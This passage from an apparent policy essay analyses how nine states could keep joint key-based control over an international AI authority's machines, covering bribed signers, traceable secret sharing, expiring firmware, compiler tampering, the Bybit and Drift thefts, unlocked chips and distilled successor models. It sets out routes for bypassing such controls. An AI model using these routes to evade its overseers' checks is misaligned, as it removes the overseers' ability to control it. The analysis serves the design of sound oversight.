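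A signature of this kind shows which keys were used, but the people who hold those keys may not have decided to sign. When funds were stolen from Ronin, the signatures matched four Sky Mavis validators and one run by Axie DAO. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) proposes requiring several officials to sign before a halted AI agent can resume work. In his tests, all 2,000 attempts to gain approval with one captured key failed when the rule required two. But his basic design does not protect against stolen keys, and he acknowledges that an official with a valid key can approve something malicious. The record would only prevent anyone from later denying that the official's key was used.

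Signatures also cannot show why a state did not sign. If four governments let the license lapse, the others will probably learn which four, but they won't be able to tell from the signatures whether any of the four was paid to refuse.

Publishing the signers' names can help a briber check that a signer delivered the signature he bought. It also lets the director see whom to punish for refusing. Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* offers a compromise in which the public sees only that a signature is valid, but anyone with a separate tracing key can identify the signers. The states could divide that tracing key among several courts. Whoever operates the computer that combines the partial signatures can also see who took part, so the director should not operate it.

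### Tracing shares that someone has sold

A government may be able to sell a copy of its key share without leaving evidence that identifies it. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical collector who advertises for shares at $100 each and provides software to disguise them. One seller reasons that his share is useless alone and that, if many others are selling, he would only lose money by refusing. Six ministries could each justify selling in the same way.

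With ordinary Shamir shares, the dealer knows every share and could fake evidence against an honest holder. A scheme by Goyal and his co-authors prevents the dealer from framing anyone and can identify at least one holder who sold a share, with evidence that a judge can check. But an investigator needs the disguised shares themselves, which he might get if the person collecting them was an undercover agent or if the police caught her.

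Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* describes a more practical version that Boneh, Partap and Rotem developed later. In this version, the sellers build some of their shares into a program, called a reconstruction box, that reveals the secret when the buyer adds the rest. The investigator only needs to be able to run the box. Shares are twice the usual size.

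The earlier 3-of-5 example shows why tracing is possible. Suppose a box contains the shares of holders 1 and 3. An investigator enters made-up shares for holder 5, and each time he raises the share by 1, the box's answer rises by 11 (modulo 17). If the box contained the shares of holders 1 and 2, the answer would rise by 3. No other pair gives 11, so the investigator knows that holders 1 and 3 sold their shares. In the real scheme, each holder's position on the curve is a secret random number that identifies the holder.

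A seller could evade tracing if the box had the investigator's tracing key, because the box could then recognize made-up shares and refuse to answer. Goyal, Jain and Partap found in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (2025) that it was easy to build boxes that defeated every earlier tracing scheme, and they proposed stronger schemes. Farràs and Guiot proved an impossibility result for the tracing of boxes that remember earlier queries in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (2026).

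All of these schemes apply only to groups below the threshold. If six states pool their shares, they can recover the key themselves without a box. Tracing could therefore help catch a buyer's first five sellers, but it offers little against six governments that conspire directly. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) sets the same limit for a quantum version.

### Paying for reports

A reward could turn colluders against each other. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in which the first holder to prove knowledge of the secret receives a reward and all the others pay a penalty, so each colluder has to worry that another will report first.

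The penalty has to be very large. Leaving aside a service fee, it must exceed the reward plus twice the value of the key. If the key were worth $10 billion to a state and the reward were $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $21 billion. The states could collect deposits in advance.

The mechanism also cannot identify which states colluded. Suppose five of the six colluding states are willing to lose money and the sixth acts from self-interest. The sixth can join them, report first and collect the reward, while the other five and the three innocent states all pay the penalty.

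Gong and colleagues avoid this by allowing only certain groups to recover the secret, so that knowing a few members of a guilty group reveals the rest. If the names of any five members must be enough to identify the sixth, at most 12 of the 84 possible groups of six among the nine states could have the power to sign. Any three states could then block a license unless the other six formed one of those 12 groups. Even then, the mechanism would be sure to deter collusion only if every state acted from self-interest.

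Another gap is that six states can produce a threshold signature without learning the joint key, so none of them would have a secret to report. The mechanism would suit divided model weights better, because colluders would have to recover the decryption key. Rewarding individuals might be a more practical way to expose bribery, since an official in state I's foreign ministry who knows about a payment would need far less money than a government to make reporting worthwhile.

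### Ceremonies and rotation

A public signing ceremony, like those for the internet's root key, lets witnesses check that the right officials used the right devices. Witnesses might notice a substitute or a broken seal, but they would not detect a threat that an official's government had received the week before.

Boneh and colleagues write that replacing key shares regularly could have made the Ronin theft harder. Regular replacement might not have helped much, because four of the keys were in one company's systems and an intruder could have taken all four between replacements. Replacing the shares also does nothing about a bribed government, which receives a new share. Rotating the officials would force a briber to start again with their successors, but the director's leverage over their country would remain.

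Combining rotation with signatures that identify their signers also has a drawback. One design from Boneh and colleagues creates new signing keys in each period, and all members must jointly approve them, so any one of the nine states could block the replacement.

### Executive, legislature and court

If each state divided its share among its executive, legislature and highest court, the cost of bribing a country would depend on how many of the three had to agree. Suppose bribing state I's executive costs 1, its legislature 2 and its court 4.

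| Bodies that must agree | Cost of I's signature | Cost of I's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| any one | 1 | 7 |
| any two | 3 | 3 |
| all three | 7 | 1 |

When the executive held the whole share, a briber could buy either a signature or a refusal for 1. Requiring two of the three bodies to sign makes both more expensive. Requiring all three makes a signature most expensive to buy, but lets a briber obtain a refusal by paying only the cheapest body.

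These prices assume that the three bodies decide separately. If one party controls the legislature and appoints the judges, winning over its leader may be enough. Even independent bodies would all fear losing the country's chips, so the division protects better against a private bribe than against pressure on the whole country. The division would also slow an emergency stop, since a legislature may be in recess. A court might later have to rule on whether an order it had signed was lawful.

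Dividing the shares also gives thieves more targets, because there are 27 devices to guard instead of nine. Investigators would need tracing methods that work for such nested rules. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) extends tracing beyond simple thresholds.

### When the colluders end up in charge

Boneh and Komlo give the example of a bank where three of five executives must approve a transfer. If the transfer is fraudulent, an accountable signature identifies the three who approved it. That should deter them, because the bank, the police and the courts will still be able to act against them afterwards.

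Six governments that seized the authority might have much less to fear. They could reissue the key shares to themselves and withhold licenses from the other three states. Everyone would know who they were, but those three would need working chips to run their economies and armies, and the six would control the supply.

Suppose a government expects to gain $10 billion by joining the six and would lose $50 billion if punished. The threat of punishment deters it only if the chance of being punished is more than one in five, even if discovery is certain. Gong and colleagues' rewards have a similar weakness, since they depend on the assumption that no outsider offers the colluders unlimited gains, and lasting control of an AI authority could be worth more than any deposit.

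Attribution should work better against smaller abuses. If six states wrongly cut off one company for a month, the other three would still have their courts, their trade and most of their chips, and could punish the six. The treaty could also require a waiting period before key shares passed to new holders, to give the other states time to respond while they still could. With a signature list, the authority's machines could enforce the delay if nobody had changed the software that counted the days.

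## Software updates and redesign that bypass the keys

A voting rule, waiting period or license check works only while the machines run the software that enforces it. If the director's engineers installed an update that changed the number of signatures required for a license from six to zero, the machines would run without any of the nine states' key shares, and nobody would have to steal or buy one.

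A software change that bypasses the keys can be very small. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a short program that an AI chip's security processor could use to decide whether to accept an update. The program checks each signature against a list of authorized signers, ignores duplicates, and accepts the update if at least k signatures are valid. Anyone who can change k or the list controls all later updates. The design deliberately allows these changes because the signers may want to admit a new member or require more votes.

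Chips such as the H100 already check their firmware's signature at startup, which keeps outsiders from altering the firmware but doesn't stop whoever holds the signing key. In cars, according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), the manufacturer's root key authorizes intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. A thief with the signing keys could send malicious firmware with valid signatures to many cars. Similarly, if the nine states divided the root key among themselves but left an intermediate key with the director's engineers, the engineers could sign new firmware without the states' approval.

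An attacker might avoid the license check without writing new firmware, by reinstalling a version from before the check was added. Those versions still have valid signatures. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes the usual defense, in which the chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up.

### Firmware that expires every three months

The nine states could also apply Aarne and Petrie's scheme for AI chips to the authority's own machines. In this scheme, every approving state signs each new set of rules, which expires unless some of those states extend it. The rules are part of the firmware. During assembly, the manufacturer puts the approving states' public keys into each device. The device has a clock, and it locks if its owner hasn't installed a newer version of the firmware before the current one expires.

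The first versions might last only a month so the approvers could fix bugs quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting owners decide when to update and report which version they use. But a state could report the new version and then go back to the old one. Even if the chips prevented that, it could wait until its rivals had installed stricter rules, and break those rules before installing them itself.

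Expiry dates prevent this but bring back the risk of deadlock, since any two of the three approvers can block both a new version and a majority extension. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if the two used it to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

If one approver could grant extensions alone, B might sign stricter rules for April to June and secretly extend the old ones over the same months. A and C would struggle to find out. Proving that B signed something is easy, but *Technical Options* notes that proving B did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that contains B's key.

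A state that has found a way around the rules can also veto the fix. Suppose B finds a firmware flaw that lets it ignore the limits, and engineers in A and C later find the same flaw. The patch needs B's signature, and B could argue about its wording for months. A and C could extend the current version to keep their chips running, but B could still exploit the flaw.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to estimate when breaking an agreement would be worthwhile. Cooperation is worth 1 to each rival, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth nothing. A race also has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the first rival to break the agreement has a chance p of winning, its expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.9 × p, which is more than 1 only if p is above 0.74. If winning were worth 2, the threshold would fall to 0.56.

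They think inspectors could probably detect cheating fast enough to keep p below 0.74. But they warn that p may be higher when chips enforce the rules, because the other side is still bound by limits the cheater has escaped. If the cheater could also veto the repair, its advantage would last longer.

### Serial numbers, fallbacks and ratchets

Chips could report their firmware version, which would expose most secret extensions. A state could still claim that some of its chips were lost in transit when it had moved them to a hidden data center.

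Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key in a secure device that gives every signature a serial number or a date. If B's device had already signed a new version for April to June, it would not sign an extension of the old version for those months. They leave the details for further research. The other approvers would need to be sure that B had no second copy of its key.

One remedy in *Technical Options* is for each operating license to state the oldest firmware version a chip may use. If licenses needed six signatures, B's secret extension would be useless once its chips' current licenses expired. With three-month licenses, B could still ignore the new rules for up to three months.

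Deadlock would be less harmful if chips fell back to a baseline ruleset instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie think that if this ruleset allowed most ordinary uses, the approvers might not need extensions at all. However, *Technical Options* points out that repairing a security flaw in a fallback that nobody could revoke would require the cooperation of the chips' owners.

The approvers could also limit future rules, for instance by banning any rule that puts a particular state at a disadvantage. Aarne and Petrie expect such limits to be hard to define precisely enough for a machine to apply. The nine states might try a simpler limit, such as banning updates that reduce the number of signatures a license needs. But an update could leave the six-signature requirement in the settings and add code that ignores it. A check built into the circuitry, as in Petrie's security blocks, would be safe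 from software updates, but the states could never repair it.

A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction. In Aarne and Petrie's version, rules can only become more permissive. The easiest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, so that owners install only those that give them more freedom. This would protect owners from abusive new rules, but nobody could add a restriction after discovering a new danger or make owners fix a flaw.

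Aarne and Petrie think such a ratchet might suit the period after a major AI accident. New chips would start with a ban on almost all large workloads, and the approvers would gradually permit those they considered safe. But on the authority's own machines, this ratchet would favor the director, because the states could loosen his limits but never tighten them.

### Checking that a program matches its source code

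Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a file that machines can run but people can hardly read. The director could show the nine states harmless source code and ask them to sign a file compiled from different code.

Reproducible builds make this much harder. The developers remove anything that varies between compilations, such as the date, so the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Each state could then compile the update in its own laboratory and sign it only if the result matched the director's file.

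This works only if the compiler has not been tampered with. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He had altered a compiler so that it added a hidden fault whenever it compiled the Unix login program. It also added the same alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so Thompson could delete them from the source code without removing them from the compiler.

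Ken Thompson tried his compiler attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed, according to *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). He also altered the tool they could have used to inspect the compiled file. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his conclusion: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson added that such faults are even harder to find in the lowest levels of a machine, such as its microcode.

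If the nine laboratories all used the same corrupted compiler, they would all produce the same corrupted file, and the match would give them false confidence. Diverse double-compiling tests for this with a second, unrelated compiler. Suppose the states suspect compiler X, which its makers built by having X compile its own source code. The states take these steps:

1. They compile X's source code with another compiler, Y. This gives them a working version of X, although its file differs from the original because Y translates code differently.
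2. They use this new version to compile X's source code again.
3. They compare the result with the original X. If X is honest and its builds are reproducible, the two files should be identical.

A compiler that had been tampered with would pass the test only if the second compiler used to check it contained the same hidden code. The states should therefore choose a second compiler written by people unlikely to have colluded with the makers of the first.

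The source code itself may still be unsafe. Aarne and Petrie warn that even an open design can hide a subtle weakness, and mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend that designers from countries that distrust each other justify every choice to one another.

### Public logs and separate signing roles

The director might also show one update to the inspectors and send a different one to a single data center. A public log that anyone could read, and to which its operator could only add entries, would make this difficult. The machines would install an update only with proof that it was in the log, so the director could not use a secret version without publishing it. Somebody would still have to read the log, preferably during a waiting period before the machines installed the update.

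Collective signing makes it harder for the log's operator to show different entries to different readers. Many witnesses, such as universities and courts in several countries, sign each new entry after checking that it follows from the earlier ones, and machines reject entries with too few signatures. The witnesses confirm only that everyone sees the same list and do not vouch for the updates themselves.

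The Update Framework, an open-source system for distributing software safely, gives different jobs to different keys, each with its own threshold:

| Role | What its signatures establish | How the nine states might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | which keys belong to each role | eight of nine states |
| Targets | which files the machines may install | six of nine states |
| Snapshot | which versions belong together | six of nine states |
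| Timestamp | which snapshot is the latest | one automatic service, signing daily |

To replace the root keys, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign. If the daily timestamp stops arriving, a machine can detect that someone may be withholding an update. A thief who stole only the timestamp key could hide a new update for a while but couldn't install one of his own. Timestamps would also help against B's secret extensions, as long as B could not issue timestamps by itself.

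### Signers who approved something they did not see

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving its authorized signers. At least three people had to approve each transfer from the wallet that held the money, and they did so through a website run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the thieves had tricked one of the supplier's developers and taken over his computer, which let them change the website. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) cites the same finding from an interim report by the investigators Sygnia. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean intelligence unit.

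The altered website worked normally for other customers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that Bybit's signers saw a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but they signed an instruction to replace the program that controlled the wallet. The signatures were valid, so the old program carried out the replacement. The new program belonged to the thieves, who no longer needed Bybit's signatures.

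The signers' own devices may have shown the real data, but in a form that is very hard to read. One clue was an unusual type of operation, though Bybit had used one for a legitimate transfer in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and approved the data without checking it carefully.

The three signers offered little more protection than one, because they all relied on the same website. The nine states would have the same weakness if every ministry reviewed updates with software that the director supplied. Each state should prepare its own description of each update, and its signing device should show in plain words any change to the number of signatures required. Rivas and colleagues also argue that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could only make transfers. The states could similarly sign licenses on separate devices that cannot sign software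 updates.

The Wilson Center suggests previewing the effect of a transaction before signing it. The states could preview each update in a similar way by first installing it on an isolated copy of the authority's machines. That would catch many mistakes, but it could miss malicious code that activates only at one site or after a certain date, as the Bybit script ran only for Bybit.

Approvals that never expire are a different danger, as a theft from the trading platform Drift in April 2026 showed. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could make any administrative change, with immediate effect. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an attacker misled two members into signing transactions in advance, using a feature that kept their signatures valid indefinitely. The council changed its membership on March 27, which canceled those signatures, but by March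 30 the attacker had collected new ones. On April 1 the attacker used them to take control of the platform, then withdrew about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes.

BlockSec, a security company, based this account on public transaction records and Drift's timeline, before Drift published a full report. Garcia (2026) reports in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* that industry experts suspected North Korea.

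BlockSec thinks a delay before administrative changes took effect would have given Drift time to stop the transfer. The nine states could have their machines wait 14 days after the last signature before installing an update, and reject any signature more than a month old. They should also take extra care when a government replaces the officials who hold its key. BlockSec suggests that Drift's change of members may have helped the attacker, because signers expect unusual requests at such times.

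### New chips without the lock

The director or a company could also leave the locked machines alone and buy unlocked ones. Suppose that every AI chip in the world now has a lock, that no new chip has one, and that total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. The locked chips' share of computing power would fall to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three, even if nobody broke a lock or retired a chip.

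The 2.5-fold rate is an assumption. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. O'Gara and colleagues give a similar rate for the largest training runs. These figures do not measure the world's total computing power, because a company can also enlarge its biggest training run by using more of its existing chips. The table shows how the result depends on the growth rate and on how many new chips have locks.

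| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold growth, no new locks | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Fourfold growth, no new locks | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 2.5-fold growth, locks on 90% of new computing power | 94% | 92% | 91% |

The last row looks much better, but the 9% of computing power left unlocked after three years would be almost one and a half times what all the world's chips had at the start.

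Growth would help the states if they began with unlocked chips and required a lock on every new one. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the unlocked share would fall to 6.4% in three years. The old chips would be as powerful as before, though, and better algorithms might let their owners train more capable models on them.

The states would also have to check that the new locks worked. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a manufacturer secretly included 1,000 altered chips, the chance that inspectors would test at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance would be 95% with 3,000 altered chips, but only about 10% with 100. Random testing is therefore better at preventing a large secret data center than at preventing the escape of one model, which may take only one altered device.

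### Work moved elsewhere, successor models and new treaty rules

Some work could move to chips that the rules don't cover. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors from their study of enforcement, and say further research is needed to establish whether these could be used for violations. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one cloud company could divide its work among several others.

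Because the authority licenses other people's chips, the director could move his work even more easily by asking a friendly company to run the authority's models on its own licensed machines. If the states then stopped the authority's data centers, the models would keep running at the company until its licenses expired.

A successor model could also run without the keys. Suppose loading the authority's present model takes key shares from six states. The director's engineers could use that model's answers to train a smaller one, a method called distillation, and store the new model unencrypted. Ansari lists distillation among the ways developers might get around limits on training. If the smaller model could do most of the enforcement work, the director would have little need for the original. The states' control should therefore cover every model the authority's machines produce, including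 those created after the states signed the treaty.

New treaty rules can bypass the keys without any engineering. Members might vote to transfer the authority's work to a new agency with its own machines, which the nine states' keys would not control. They might also let the director choose the officials who hold the shares. In Bosnia, the UN secretary-general could transfer his key for air strikes to a general without any change to the aircraft. Amending a rule that protects the keys should be at least as hard as using them.

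### One threshold for every change

The states could require joint approval for every change that might bypass their keys, including software updates, successor models, new keys, machine purchases and amendments to the rules. They would need to cover all of these, because an attacker will use the easiest route. For example, if a license requires six signatures and an update requires five, but the director can buy machines alone, he can bypass the keys through a purchase that needs no signatures.

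Requiring the same six signatures for everything would still leave a weakness. A license gives the director another three months, while a malicious update could free him permanently, so he could afford to pay much more for signatures on the update. Updates to the signature check should therefore need more signatures than a license does, perhaps eight.

However, a higher threshold makes repairs slower and easier to block. Suppose each government takes ten days on average to review an update, with review times that vary independently and follow an exponential distribution, so that most are shorter than ten days and a few are much longer. These are the average waits:

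| Signatures needed | States that can block the repair | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 10 days |
| 7 | 3 | 13 days |
| 8 | 2 | 18 days |
| 9 | 1 | 28 days |

With a 14-day waiting period, an update that needs eight signatures would take 32 days on average. During that time, anyone who read the public log could use the repair to work out how to exploit the flaw. If the director's engineers sent a new update every week, the reviewers might also start approving updates without reading them.

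*Technical Options* suggests different thresholds for different updates, such as a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. The states could put the signature check on its own small processor and require eight signatures to change the check, but perhaps only three to change other software. This would speed up most repairs, but it would work only if the other software could not interfere with the check. The states would have to test that separation themselves.

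In an emergency, the treaty could let three states approve a temporary repair that expires after 14 days unless six confirm it. The repair should not be able to alter the signature check, because a repair that disabled the check could also disable its own expiry date.

Purchases need a different approach, since nine governments can't vote on every replacement fan. They could approve a list of machine types and inspect a random sample of deliveries. The inspectors would have to open some of the machines, because a supplier could put an approved model number on an altered machine.

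A flaw in the signature check would be the hardest to repair, since the patch would need eight signatures. Until the states approved it, they would have to either stop the authority's machines or run them with a flaw that the director might already know about. If two states refused to sign, the other seven could not fix the flaw. They could refuse to renew the license, but a director who had already exploited the flaw might no longer need one.
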